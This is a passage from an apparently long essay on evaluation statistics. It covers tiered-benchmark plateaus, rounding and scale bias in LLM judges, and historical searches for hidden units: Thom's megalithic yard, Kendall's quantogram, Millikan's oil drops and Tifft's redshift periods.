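On a test with two equal tiers, the score curve flattens in the middle only if the tiers' difficulties differ by more than 2 ln(2 + √3), or about 2.6. At that distance, a model halfway between the tiers gets 79% of the easy items right and 21% of the hard ones. Real tiers contain a range of difficulties, which smooths the curve, so the gap probably has to be larger in practice.

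In many benchmarks with labelled tiers, the gaps in difficulty are much smaller than this. *LED-BENCH* (2026), which tests how well models read engineering drawings, has medium and hard questions, and the 11 models it compares scored only 3 to 13 points lower on the hard ones. On the logistic curve, this is a difference in difficulty of at most about 0.8. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which bases its difficulty levels on human candidates' exam results, reports differences of at least 25 points between tiers, where 25 points corresponds to a gap of about 1 near the middle of the curve.

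*CARTE* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge about the regions of France, comes closer. Most models exceeded 80% on its easy tier, while the best locally run model got 40.3% on the hard tier. The gap between the tiers would be about 1.8 logits if that model scored 80% on the easy questions, and about 3.3 if it scored 95%. The larger gap would be enough for a plateau if the benchmark had few questions in between, but CARTE also has a medium tier, which should fill in part of the gap. The hard tier is also made up of questions that models got wrong, including any they missed through bad luck, so the gap may be smaller for models that weren't used to sort the questions. A second round of human checks on 149 suspiciously hard questions supported their validity, which makes faulty questions a less likely explanation for the low scores.

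Artificial Analysis cut the 70 physics problems in CritPt v2 to 40 by removing an easy tier of 30, which seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Those 30 problems make up 43% of the full set. For models that always solve them, scores of 45% and 72% on the 40 harder problems become 69% and 84% on the full set, so the gap shrinks from 27 points to 15. The company's choice of problems therefore affects how large the gap between two models appears.

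Problems that people find much harder may not be harder for a model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page describes a mathematics benchmark whose first three tiers run from undergraduate problems to ones for advanced graduate students, and whose fourth tier is research-level. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on the fourth. The fourth tier has 43 problems, two of them public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, so the standard error is about 5 points and the two scores may be less close than they look. Still, there is no sign of the large gap that a plateau would need. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the fourth tier. In a single run, that score means the model missed one problem, and the next possible score is 100%.

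FrontierMath also had a hidden tier of flawed problems. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of its problems, and a corrected version in June addressed errors in 42%. When a reference answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong. If a third of the reference answers were wrong, even a perfect model would level off at 67%, and its developers might mistake this for a limit on its abilities. After the corrections, Epoch AI found that all scores were higher and the rankings were similar.

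To test for a tier effect, an evaluator can plot each tier, or preferably each item, separately. If every curve rises smoothly and only their average levels off, the plateau comes from the mix of items. If the models have stalled, the curves for items of middling difficulty will also be flat. If the test has no such items, the evaluator must write some to distinguish the two cases. The horizontal axis must be a measure from outside the test, such as training compute or scores on another benchmark, because ability estimated from the same two tiers would depend on the assumed curve in the region where the test has no items.

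### Judges with favourite numbers

Many tasks have no single right answer, so evaluators ask people or language models to rate the results. People who answer on a scale from 1 to 7 must choose a whole number, so individual ratings are discrete by design. Brown and Heathers point out that the step from 1 to 2 need not mean the same as the step from 2 to 3, so such ratings do not form an interval scale. People also round when they don't have to. In censuses, too many people give ages ending in 0 or 5, which demographers call heaping.

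Language models round heavily too. *One Size Fits None* (2026) examined the percentages that models recommended when asked how to divide up an investment. Without web search, between 89% and 100% of the percentages were multiples of 5, depending on the model, although the prompt did not ask for round numbers. If all whole percentages were equally likely, the share would be 20%. Exceeding that baseline shows little, because the parts of a portfolio have to add up to 100 and human advisers also like round numbers. The effect of web search is more telling. It lowered the share to between 63% and 69% for the GPT-5.4 models, so the amount of rounding evidently depends on how the model arrives at its answer.

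Ratings need a more careful test, because many identical grades may be correct. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on different numerical ranges and changed nothing else. On a range from 0 to 5, it gave a 5 in 78.9% of 2,284 gradings. That alone proves little, since many of the tasks were mathematics problems and the answers may have been fully right. On a range from 6.2 to 7.2, however, it gave 7.0 most often, in 58.5% of gradings. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, a 7.0 is worth only 80, so an answer could lose 20 points because the top of the range was not a round number.

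Kim and colleagues compared these grades with the judge's grades for the same answers on a range from 0 to 100. On the range from 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5% of the grades differed by more than 10 points after conversion to the same scale. For ranges of the same width that ended on a whole number, such as 6 to 7, the figure was 14% to 16%. A tendency to give round numbers does not fully explain the results, because the judge gave 4.6 most often on a range from 3.7 to 4.7.

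They also tried telling the judge to give the stated maximum to any fully correct or excellent answer, this time using grades on the 0-to-5 range as the baseline. On a set of mathematics problems, the instruction cut the share of large disagreements on the 6.2-to-7.2 range from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended requests, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. The instruction works best where the judge can tell that an answer is right, which is also where ratings are least needed.

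Different judges' scores also cluster at different points on the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models graded the same solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two Qwen models gave mostly grades near 10, while two GPT-OSS models used much of the range. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found a judge that tended to give 4s, and *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) examines a tendency to avoid both ends of the scale when scoring clinical tests. If the clusters reflected the quality of the work, judges grading the same work should produce clusters at roughly the same scores.

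Some of these preferences appear even when there is nothing to judge. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) asked models for random numbers within a scoring range. Llama favoured the highest scores, Gemma favoured both the lowest and the highest, and Qwen and Mistral favoured the number 1. The preferences changed with the range and the task description, so evaluators have to measure them again for each new task to correct for them.

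Evaluators add to the bunching because they usually keep only the judge's most probable grade. If a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3, both receive a 4. *TrustJudge* (2025) instead averages the grades, weighted by their probabilities, which gives 4.4 and 3.6. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) similarly treats the reported grade as a rounded version of a continuous judgment, and tests how much the results depend on the number of grades. Averaging helps if the rounding happens at the last step, but it can't help much if the judge already puts nearly all its probability on a number it gives often.

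Changing the rating format is the most direct check. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reverses the scale, so that low numbers mean good work, and then converts the grades back. The verdicts should stay the same if a judge follows the meaning of the grades, but the converted grades will be lower if it favours high numbers. Because judges are not perfectly consistent even on the same question, the study compares the disagreement between the two scales with the disagreement from repeating the original question. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) uses human ratings of sentiment and toxicity as an outside reference for AI ratings, with everything converted to a seven-point scale. When the judges used a range from −3 to 3, 37% of the set-ups had an average bias of more than 0.2 points. The share was 7% with a range of 0 to 1 and 10% with a range of 0 to 100.

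Bunching seems to distort the distances between scores more than their order. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* repeated its grading with two other prompts, averaging 64 grades per solution from each GPT-OSS judge. Score levels changed, but the rankings under different prompts correlated above 0.9. A judge's rankings can therefore be fairly reliable even when the gaps between its scores, which any claim about steps depends on, mean very little.

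## The megalithic yard and tests for an unknown unit

An evaluator who knows how many items a benchmark has can easily explain the spacing of its scores. Deciding whether a set of measurements has a unit is much harder when nobody knows how large the unit would be. Statisticians worked on this problem during a long dispute over prehistoric stone circles, and their methods would also apply to a set of AI scores.

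### Thom's stone circles

Alexander Thom, a Scottish engineer who taught at Oxford, spent much of his life surveying Britain's rings of standing stones, which date from roughly 3000 to 1500 BC. Thom (1961), in *The Geometry of Megalithic Man*, argued that the rings' diameters were close to whole multiples of 5.44 feet more often than chance would allow. He called this length the megalithic fathom and half of it, 2.72 feet, the megalithic yard. He could not tell which was the length of the builders' measuring rod, but he thought the unit was the same throughout Britain, and he reported the same result however he grouped the circles.

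Thom (1966) extended the claim in *Megaliths and Mathematics*, writing that the builders measured between the centres of the stones, sometimes used half yards and perhaps quarter yards, and had a longer rod of 2½ yards. Many of the rings are not true circles, so Thom fitted them with egg shapes and ellipses based on right-angled triangles whose sides were whole numbers of yards or half yards. He found that the perimeters were usually close to a multiple of 2½ yards. He put the yard at "just over 2.72 ft". Angell (1976), in *Stone circles*, gives Thom's claimed precision as ±0.003 feet, or about a millimetre. Thom inferred that some headquarters must have sent out standard rods.

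Thom had no written record or surviving rod from the circles to give him a length to test, so he had to derive the unit from the same diameters he then used as evidence for it.

### Why almost any lengths fit some unit

The statistician John Hammersley had already shown, as Thom acknowledged, that almost any random set of diameters will yield an apparent unit. For example, a unit of 5.2 feet fits the arbitrary lengths of 31, 47 and 68 feet well. Six units make 31.2 feet, nine make 46.8 and thirteen make 67.6, so no length is more than 0.4 feet from a multiple. If someone had proposed 5.2 feet before seeing the lengths, a fit this close would have had a probability of about 1 in 275. But nobody did, and a search through enough candidate units will usually find one that fits as well.

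Thom relied on two papers by the statistician Simon Broadbent, published in 1955 and 1956. Broadbent's test measures how far each length is from the nearest multiple of a candidate unit q. If the lengths have nothing to do with q, these distances are spread evenly between −q/2 and q/2, and the average of their squares is q²/12. If the builders really used q, the distances bunch around zero and the average is smaller. One way to write the test is therefore as a ratio:

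R = (average squared distance from the nearest multiple) / (q²/12)

With no unit, R is close to 1 and has a standard deviation of about 0.89/√N, where N is the number of lengths. For 169 lengths that is 0.07, so a value below about 0.84 would occur by chance 1% of the time.

This threshold is right only for a unit named in advance. Robert Strutt had such a unit in 1901, when he asked whether atomic weights were closer to whole numbers than chance would explain. Broadbent's second paper covers the harder case, where the unit comes from the data and the threshold has to be stricter. Thom applied that method to his circle diameters and concluded that the unit definitely existed and had the same value in England and Scotland.

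### Kendall's quantogram

Kendall (1974), in *Hunting quanta*, took up the problem again with the larger body of surveys that Thom had by then collected. David Kendall, a Cambridge statistician, replaced the squared distances with a cosine. For lengths Y₁ to Y_N and a candidate unit q, he calculated

φ(q) = √(2/N) × [cos(2πY₁/q) + … + cos(2πY_N/q)]

and plotted φ against the candidates. The plot is called a cosine quantogram, "quantum" being the statisticians' word for a unit of this kind. A length that is an exact multiple of q adds 1 to the sum, a length halfway between two multiples subtracts 1, and a length a quarter of a unit from a multiple adds nothing. A high peak therefore means that many lengths are near multiples of that candidate. *The Cosine Quantogram*, a methods note from an Emory University project on the Greek sanctuary at Samothrace, points out that the highest peak is also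 the maximum-likelihood estimate of the unit, if the errors follow a bell-shaped distribution called the von Mises distribution.

The factor √(2/N) makes heights comparable between data sets of different sizes. Under the null model, in which there is no unit, the cosines average zero and their squares average one half. The height at any one candidate is then approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, if there are many lengths and they span many multiples of q. If every length is an exact multiple of q, the height is √(2N), the largest value possible.

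Real builders make mistakes. If their errors have a standard deviation s, the expected height at the true unit is

√(2N) × e^(−2π²(s/q)²)

With 169 lengths, this gives about 8.3 if the typical error is a fifth of the unit, 5.4 if it is a quarter, and 3.1 if it is three tenths. A fairly small increase in the builders' error therefore turns an obvious signal into a doubtful one.

### Eight benchmark scores

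The quantogram works on test scores in the same way. Suppose eight models score 30, 37.5, 42.5, 50, 52.5, 62.5, 65 and 77.5 on a benchmark. With N = 8, the factor √(2/N) is 0.5 and the largest possible height is 4.

| Candidate unit (points) | Sum of the eight cosines | Height of the quantogram |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 5 | −2 | −1 |
| 7.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

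The quantogram reaches its maximum at 2.5, because every score is a multiple of 2.5. It reaches the same height at a half (1.25), a third or a quarter of 2.5, because any multiple of 2.5 is also a multiple of these. Analysts usually choose the largest unit that fits. Thom had the same uncertainty about the fathom and the yard, since diameters that are all multiples of 5.44 feet are also multiples of 2.72 feet.

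The benchmark has 40 items, so all eight scores had to be multiples of 2.5. If all scores with one decimal place had been equally likely, the probability of this would have been about 1 in 150 billion. A significance test can therefore rule out chance, but it can't distinguish a unit in the models from one that the benchmark imposes.

Kendall faced a milder version of this problem with surveyors' rounded measurements, since rounding to the nearest ten centimetres creates a ten-centimetre unit. *The Cosine Quantogram* describes his remedy, which is to "unround" the data first by adding to each measurement a random amount of up to half the rounding interval in either direction. An evaluator could do the same for a benchmark with a known spacing of 2.5 points by adding a random amount of up to 1.25 points in either direction to each score. The expected height at 2.5 would fall from 4 to zero.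 If the scores had all been multiples of 10 points, however, the peak at 10 would keep about 90% of its height. Unrounding therefore removes the effect of the item count but keeps most of the evidence for any much larger unit.

### Correcting for the search

Under the null model, the quantogram has a 1% probability of exceeding 2.33 at a single candidate named in advance. Scanning a range of candidates gives many chances to exceed 2.33, so the highest peak found should be compared with the highest peak that random lengths would produce anywhere in that range. Kendall treated the whole curve as one random object and showed that, for large samples, the test amounts to asking whether a stretch of a Gaussian process, a kind of random curve, has an unusually high maximum. Csörgő (1980), in *On the quantogram of Kendall and Kent*, later proved a related limit theorem under weaker assumptions about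 the lengths.

A standard approximation for curves of this kind shows how large the correction is. If D is the typical length (strictly, the root mean square) and the search runs from a smallest candidate a to a largest candidate b, the expected number of times that the curve rises through a height h is roughly

(1/a − 1/b) × D × e^(−h²/2)

Suppose the circles are typically 60 feet across and the search covers units from 2 to 10 feet. With random diameters, the test statistic would rise above the supposed 1% level of 2.33 about 1.6 times on average, so a researcher should expect to find a "significant" unit in data that have none. The threshold would have to be about 3.9 to reduce the chance of a false peak anywhere in the range to 1%. A wider search or larger circles would require a higher threshold.

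The approximation is poor for small samples, so Kendall also ran simulations, some with a unit built into the artificial data and some without. The cleanest way to use them is to record the highest peak anywhere in the search range for each simulated data set, then count how many of these exceed the highest peak in the real data.

Not all later users of the method do this. In *Perches, Post-holes and Grids*, Barnes and Kendall (2017) looked for a unit in the ground plans of Anglo-Saxon buildings (Wilfrid Kendall, not David). They simulated 499 quantograms and drew a boundary through the fifth-highest value at each candidate unit. A random curve has a 1% chance of crossing that boundary at any particular candidate, but a larger chance of crossing it somewhere. For large church buildings they found a single clear peak at 4.82 metres. This result may well remain significant after a full correction,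 because the peak rises well above the boundary and they considered only units between about 3 and 6.5 metres realistic, which limits the opportunities for a chance crossing.

Barnes and Kendall's result for smaller buildings is weaker. The two main peaks in 110 measurements were outside the realistic range, and the higher was at 1.68 metres. Because 1.68 is close to a third of 5.05, they took this as support for a unit of 5.05 metres that an earlier researcher had proposed. But lengths in whole multiples of 5.05 metres would have produced a peak at 5.05 as well. The builders may have divided the unit into thirds, as Barnes and Kendall suggest, but a researcher who accepts fractions of a proposed unit has more ways to find a match.

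The method is still in use. *Early evidence for capacity standardisation in Western Europe* (Poigt, Gorgues and Dumas, 2025) applies it to the volumes of pots from a cemetery in southern France and concludes that some potters worked to standard capacities nearly 3,000 years ago. The researchers compared the real quantogram with 100 randomised data sets, which can establish a probability of about 1% but not one much lower. They also warn that the quantogram produces false positives in small samples, so they check each candidate against a plot of where the volumes cluster.

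A researcher can also choose the unit from one half of the data and test only that unit on the other half. The test then involves no search, so the ordinary threshold of 2.33 applies. Thom's statement that English and Scottish circles gave the same yard is an informal version of this check and was one of the better arguments for the unit.

### What the reanalyses found

Kendall's main data set had 169 circle diameters from Scotland, England and Wales. He left out the eggs and other fitted shapes because fitting them involves decisions that could favour a unit. A surveyor can choose the type of curve, the triangle beneath it and whether to count in yards, half yards or rods of 2½ yards, which gives a lot of freedom to arrive at whole numbers. No correction for searching through values of q accounts for these choices.

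Summaries of Kendall's paper differ on how strongly he supported a unit. The biographical article *Alexander Thom* quotes him as rejecting, at the 1% level, a smooth distribution of diameters with no unit. Another summary reports that the evidence from circles and eggs together only just supported the fathom, and that the 112 most accurately measured circles alone did not settle the question. Both report that Kendall found much stronger evidence for a unit in the Scottish circles than in the English ones, so the agreement Thom had reported between the two countries did not hold up well.

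Even a firm rejection of a smooth distribution would not show that the builders used the megalithic yard. Thom noted that many of the smaller circles are about 22 feet across. He read this as eight yards, a convenient diameter because it gives a circumference of almost exactly 25 yards. But a fashion for circles of that size would also raise the quantogram at 22 feet divided by any whole number, including at 5.5 and 2.75 feet.

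P. R. Freeman published a Bayesian analysis in 1976. In this type of analysis, the analyst gives every candidate unit in some range a prior probability, calculates how likely the observed diameters are under each candidate, and averages the results. Averaging penalizes searching through many candidates. Suppose the best candidates explain the data 1,000 times better than the null model but make up only a hundredth of the prior range, and the rest explain the data badly. The overall evidence for a unit is then a factor of about 10. A drawback is that the answer depends on the range. Doubling the range by adding more bad candidates would halve the factor to 5.

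Freeman's conclusions were similar to Kendall's. He also found that two other units fitted the diameters as well as the megalithic yard did. This raises a problem for Thom that a weak significance level does not, because the case for a national standard rod depends on the particular length. If three lengths fit equally well, the data may support some regularity in the circles without showing that 2.72 feet is special.

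Both statisticians worried about which circles to include. Kendall thought agreement on the data set was the "vital prerequisite" for a decisive test. Freeman's *The Statistical Approach*, a later chapter on claims about prehistoric astronomy, describes how biased selection of sites can mislead and proposes rules for collecting better data. In *Stone Circles and Megalithic Mathematics*, Barnatt and Moir (1984) kept only Thom's data from well-preserved stone circles and found the remaining evidence for the yard "equivocal". They thought builders had laid out most of the non-circular rings by eye, which would make the whole-number triangles a product of Thom's fitting.

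### Pacing

The megalithic yard, 2.72 feet, is close to an ordinary human step, and several critics have suggested that the builders paced out their circles. In *Revisiting the Megalithic Yard*, Mooers and Burley asked 17 students to walk 1,327 feet and count their steps. The average step was 2.67 feet when the students walked normally and 2.85 feet when told to keep a steady, measured pace. Mooers and Burley then scaled the result down for the shorter height of Neolithic men and got 2.67 feet, within 2% of the megalithic yard.

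They say that the experiment was not rigorous, and the close agreement depends on which walk they scaled. Their method gives about 2.69 feet for the measured pace but about 2.52 for the normal walk. The experiment does show that a yard of roughly this length needs no elaborate explanation.

The variation between students is a problem for the pacing theory, though. Their measured paces ranged from 2.55 to 3.10 feet, with a standard deviation of about 5%. If different people paced out the circles, a 5% difference in step would change a 60-foot diameter by 3 feet, which is more than half a fathom. The formula for the expected height of the quantogram implies that variation on this scale would largely erase the evidence of a common unit in circles more than about 30 feet across. Kendall similarly argued that pacing would have produced larger differences between sites. Thom had also reported that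 the builders' accuracy did not get worse with length, as it would have if pacing errors had accumulated.

Pacing therefore explains why a unit would be about 2.7 feet long, but it does not explain well why large circles from all over Britain would show a strong peak at that length. It works best if the peak was never very strong, which is roughly what the reanalyses found. Mooers and Burley prefer a compromise in which builders copied an average pace onto a rod or rope. Errors would build up as copies were made from other copies, so different sites might have had slightly different yards.

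### Later opinion

Most archaeologists never believed in a universal yard, according to Baxter, a statistician who reviewed the history of quantitative methods in archaeology. *Alexander Thom* quotes the archaeoastronomer Clive Ruggles, who judged the evidence "at best marginal" after both the classical and Bayesian reanalyses. Ruggles added that even if the unit exists, its length is uncertain by centimetres, and that pacing could account for the data.

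The gap between centimetres and Thom's single millimetre comes from averaging errors over thousands of yards of total diameter. If builders aimed at multiples of the fathom in 169 circles, typically 60 feet in diameter, and missed by 1.4 feet on average, the standard error of the estimated yard would be only about 0.005 feet. But this calculation assumes that the unit exists, that every site shared it exactly, and that the analyst has assigned the right multiple to each circle. A very precise estimate of the unit is not evidence for any of these assumptions.

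Later claims about prehistoric units have been less ambitious. Mooers and Burley describe work by Chamberlain and Parker Pearson, who proposed a "long foot" at Stonehenge, possibly a shorter one at nearby Durrington Walls, and perhaps a third unit at another monument. Teather and colleagues later connected the long foot with decorated chalk drums, around which a builder could have wound a rope to measure a length. The drums are a different kind of evidence from a pattern in the circles' diameters, because their size can be measured without searching the circles for a unit. But a separate unit for each site leaves fewer measurements to test each one.

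### Fixed units in AI scores

None of the researchers behind the best-known claims about steps in AI scores claims that models' abilities come in whole multiples of a fixed amount. Wei and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues and Du and colleagues disagree about jumps and thresholds, while Zhao, Qin and colleagues found clusters of training runs. Someone else may have made such a claim, which would face the same difficulties as the megalithic yard and some that do not arise with lengths.

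Because the logistic item curve is not a straight line, scores that are evenly spaced as percentages are unevenly spaced in ability. Researchers who looked for a fixed unit on both scales would have to count both searches when they test whether the unit is real. Thom's critics did not have this problem, because feet and metres differ only by a constant factor.

Many ability scales, including the one built by Ho and colleagues, also have an arbitrary zero, but the cosine quantogram tests for multiples of a unit counted from zero. Moving every score up by half a unit would turn the quantogram's highest peak into its deepest trough. Statisticians can avoid this problem by calculating a matching sum of sines, squaring both sums and adding them, which gives a result that depends only on the spacing between scores.

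Testing more benchmarks also raises the chance of finding a false unit. If a researcher tested each of the 38 benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' collection separately, with a proper 1% threshold for each and independent results, the probability of at least one false unit would be 32%.

Most benchmarks also have too few items for this test to detect a unit. Suppose models' true scores were multiples of 10 percentage points. On a 100-item benchmark, the standard error for a model in the middle of the range is 5 points, or half that unit, and errors that large almost completely hide the pattern. The expected height of the quantogram would reach 4 only with scores from more than 150,000 models, whereas 22 models would be enough on a 1,000-item benchmark.

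## Electric charge and galaxy redshifts

Thom could measure a stone circle only as its builders had left it, but physicists looking for a unit of electric charge could change the charge on an object and measure it again. The unit they found has held up through more than a century of better measurements. The unit that an astronomer proposed in the 1970s for the redshifts of galaxies has not, although some of the evidence for it was better than Thom's.

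### One drop at a time

Early estimates of the electron's charge came mostly from groups of charged particles and gave only an average. If half the particles carry three electrons and half carry four, the average is 3.5, which doesn't show that charge comes in whole units. Robert Millikan, at the University of Chicago, and Harvey Fletcher, a graduate student, watched a single drop of oil instead. In *The Isolation of an Ion, a Precision Measurement of Its Charge* (1911), Millikan wrote that this removed the main uncertainties in earlier work, including that of the Viennese physicist Felix Ehrenhaft.

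The drop moved through air between two horizontal metal plates. With the voltage off, it fell at a steady speed at which air resistance balanced its weight. With the voltage on, it rose at a steady speed. Air resistance on a small sphere is proportional to speed, so

charge = k × (falling speed + rising speed) / E

Here E is the strength of the electric field, and k is the air resistance per unit of speed, which depends on the drop's size and the air's viscosity. Occasionally the drop captured an ion, or charged molecule, from the air. Its rising speed then changed abruptly, while k, E and the falling speed stayed the same.

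Suppose a drop falls at 0.86 millimetres per second and rises at four different speeds as its charge changes.

| Rising speed (mm/s) | Falling plus rising speed | Divided by 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.99 | 11 |
| 0.31 | 1.17 | 13 |
| 0.58 | 1.44 | 16 |
| 0.22 | 1.08 | 12 |

The rising speed changes by 0.18, 0.27 and −0.36, and the largest number that divides all three is 0.09. The totals in the second column are also multiples of 0.09. This is a separate check, because most of the total charge came from friction as the atomiser sprayed the oil, while the changes came from ions in the air. The test works without knowing k, which an experimenter needs only to convert 0.09 into an amount of charge.

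Millikan published the final results in August 1913, using 58 drops. The American Physical Society's history *August, 1913* gives his value as 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, with a stated uncertainty of 0.2%. The modern value is 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹, so Millikan's was about 0.6% too low, three times the stated uncertainty. He probably used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. The calculated charge varies as the viscosity to the power 3/2, so a 0.4% error in the viscosity would be enough to explain the difference. Such an error multiplies every charge by the same factor, so the charges remain whole-number multiples of a single unit, and Millikan was right that the unit existed.

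### Ehrenhaft's smaller charges

After Millikan's first results in 1910, Ehrenhaft reported finding much smaller charges in similar experiments, which he took as evidence of "subelectrons". According to APS Physics' *Millikan Measures the Electron's Charge*, Ehrenhaft found these charges on tiny particles of metal, and the dispute went on for years.

Metal particles are harder to interpret than oil drops, because an oil drop is very nearly a sphere of known density, while a metal particle may be irregular or porous. The calculated charge varies inversely with the square root of the assumed density. If an experimenter assumes that a particle is solid metal when it has only a quarter of that density, the calculated charge will be half the true value. With a wrong density, the charges calculated for one particle would still be multiples of a single amount, but that amount would differ from particle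 to particle. The smallest particles also jitter as air molecules hit them, which makes their speeds hard to time.

In 1913 Millikan wrote that his 58 oil drops were all those he had studied over 60 consecutive days, but his notebooks, which Caltech has published in facsimile, record many more. The historian Gerald Holton opened the debate about the omitted drops with *Subelectrons, Presuppositions, and the Millikan-Ehrenhaft Dispute* (1978), which put the omissions in the context of Millikan's quarrel with Ehrenhaft. The physicist David Goodstein later defended Millikan, arguing that the omitted drops were incomplete observations, as APS Physics reports.

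Millikan's omission of some drops casts more doubt on his stated uncertainty than on the existence of a unit of charge. Suppose he measured ten different charges on one drop, and all ten were within a tenth of a unit of a whole number of units. If charge had no unit, the probability of this would be 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million, for a unit chosen in advance. Choosing the unit that best fit the data would raise the probability, but not enough for him to get 58 such drops by discarding a hundred or so others. Omitting drops with unusual values could, however, make his final figure look more precise than it was.

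Methods that didn't use falling drops gave about the same charge. In 1901 Max Planck had calculated about 1.56 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs from the heat radiation of hot objects. In 1908 Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger got 1.55 × 10⁻¹⁹ by counting particles from a radioactive source and measuring their total charge. These methods assumed that a unit existed, but if charge came in arbitrary amounts, there would be no reason for them to agree on its size. In the 1930s, X-ray measurements of the spacing of atoms in crystals gave about 1.60 × 10⁻¹⁹, which exposed the error in the viscosity. Physicists now think that quarks, the particles inside protons, carry thirds of the unit, but no one has found a quark on its own.

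### Steps of 72 km/s

A galaxy's redshift is the proportion by which the wavelength of its light has stretched on the way to Earth. Astronomers often multiply it by the speed of light and quote the result in kilometres per second. Most of a distant galaxy's redshift comes from the expansion of the universe and the rest from its own motion, and neither should make some values more common than others.

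William Tifft, an astronomer at the University of Arizona, thought some redshift values were favoured. Bajan, Flin and colleagues, in *On the investigations of galaxy redshift periodicity*, trace the idea to plots of redshift against brightness for the Coma cluster, in which Tifft saw the galaxies fall into bands. By 1976 he was reporting that redshifts in the cluster differed by multiples of about 72 km/s. He then found peaks at 72, 144 and 216 km/s in the redshift differences between paired galaxies. He and Cocke later added periods of 36.3 km/s for one kind of galaxy and 24.2 km/s for another, about a half and a third of the original. *Large Scale Periodicity in Redshift Distribution* notes that later work did not confirm the last of these.

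The early measurements were hardly precise enough to detect a 72 km/s unit. By the formula for Kendall's quantogram, a random error of 50 km/s would leave less than a thousandth of the signal, an error of 25 km/s would leave 9%, and an error of 9 km/s would leave 73%. Tifft's 1980 analysis allowed errors of up to 50 km/s, although most of the radio measurements were accurate to about 20 km/s. Narlikar, in a sympathetic review, agreed that errors had to be below 25 km/s, and reported that the effect persisted when radio astronomers reduced them to less than 9 km/s.

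Statisticians objected to choices made during the analysis. Newman, Haynes and Terzian showed in 1989 that freely choosing the bin width or zero point can produce periodic peaks that look significant. Cocke and Tifft (1991), in *Statistical Procedure and the Significance of Periodicities in Double-Galaxy Redshifts*, replied that Tifft had followed proper procedures.

New pairs of galaxies offered a better test than more argument about the old ones. In *Selection Effects and Binary Galaxy Velocity Differences*, Schneider and Salpeter collected 102 pairs that Tifft had not used in 1980. They found peaks at zero and near 72 km/s, but the number of pairs declined smoothly beyond 72 km/s, and a single peak away from zero is not evidence of a repeating unit.

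Schneider and Salpeter also had an ordinary explanation for the bunching. Two galaxies in an elongated orbit move slowest when they are farthest apart. Astronomers looking for isolated pairs tend to reject those that look far apart on the sky, because other galaxies may be just as close. This removes many of the small velocity differences, and the rest can bunch above zero. In their model, the bunching occurs near 72 km/s if an average pair has a mass of about 300 billion Suns. If this explanation is right, the peak should move when astronomers change the separation limit or study heavier galaxies, whereas a universal unit would not change.

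A later sample lacked even the single peak. Nordgren, Terzian and Salpeter (1996), in *The distribution of galaxy pair redshifts*, measured 132 pairs and found that the number of pairs fell steadily as the redshift difference increased from zero. They saw no strong sign of a period in the whole sample and no sign of one in the 79 most isolated pairs. The earlier peak may have been partly due to chance.

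### Guthrie and Napier's test

The best evidence for Tifft's claim came from the astronomers Bruce Guthrie and Bill Napier, who set out to test it on galaxies that Tifft had not used to form it. *Quantized Redshifts* (Napier 1999) reports a period of about 71 km/s among 48 bright spiral galaxies in the Virgo cluster. Among 97 other nearby spirals, with errors of only about 3 km/s, the period was 37.5 km/s. Observations from several radio telescopes, including Jodrell Bank and Arecibo, showed the same pattern, whereas Thom had no comparable evidence for the megalithic yard.

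The choice of galaxies is a weakness. The sample of 48 Virgo spirals excludes the core of the cluster. According to Bajan and colleagues, Guthrie and Napier's earlier work found a strong period among spirals in the sparse parts of the cluster, but none among those in the dense parts and none among 77 dwarf galaxies. A physical effect might well depend on surroundings, but each way of dividing the sample also adds another chance of finding a period by coincidence.

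The periods did not quite match the predictions either. Tifft and Cocke's figure for the other spirals was about 36.2 km/s, and the new data gave 37.5. After 14 steps, or about 500 km/s, the two series are half a step apart. Napier's plot covers differences of up to 1,500 km/s, and a strict test of 36.2 would have failed over most of that range. The new galaxies therefore supported a revised period instead of the predicted one. Doubling 37.5 gives 75, which also fits poorly with the 71 km/s found in Virgo.

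### Choosing a reference frame

All these redshifts depend on a correction for the Sun's motion. The Sun travels around the centre of the Galaxy at about 220 km/s, which raises the measured redshift of galaxies behind it and lowers that of galaxies ahead. Guthrie and Napier found their periods only after removing this motion. Napier puts the uncertainty in the Sun's speed at about 30 km/s, which is most of a 37.5 km/s step. The corrections associated with their 1991 and 1996 papers used speeds of 232 and 213 km/s. For a galaxy straight ahead, changing from one speed to the other moves the redshift by half a step.

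Napier used this sensitivity to argue that the effect was real. When he varied the Sun's assumed speed and direction, the signal was strongest close to the values that other astronomers had obtained by unrelated methods. He pointed out that a fault in a telescope or in software would have no way of producing this match. This is a good argument against faulty equipment but a weaker one against chance, because Napier was now searching over speed and direction as well as the period.

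Tifft later preferred to measure motion relative to the faint radiation left over from the early universe (*Redshift quantization in the cosmic background rest frame*, 1997). Changing from the Galaxy's frame to this one shifts a redshift by between −540 and +540 km/s, depending on direction, or up to 14 steps of 37.5 km/s. The same period could appear in both frames within a small patch of sky, but not across the whole sky. Tifft also replaced the single unit with a set of allowed periods based on the ninth root of 2. If all of them are allowed, neighbouring periods are only 8% apart, so almost any measured period will be close to one of them.

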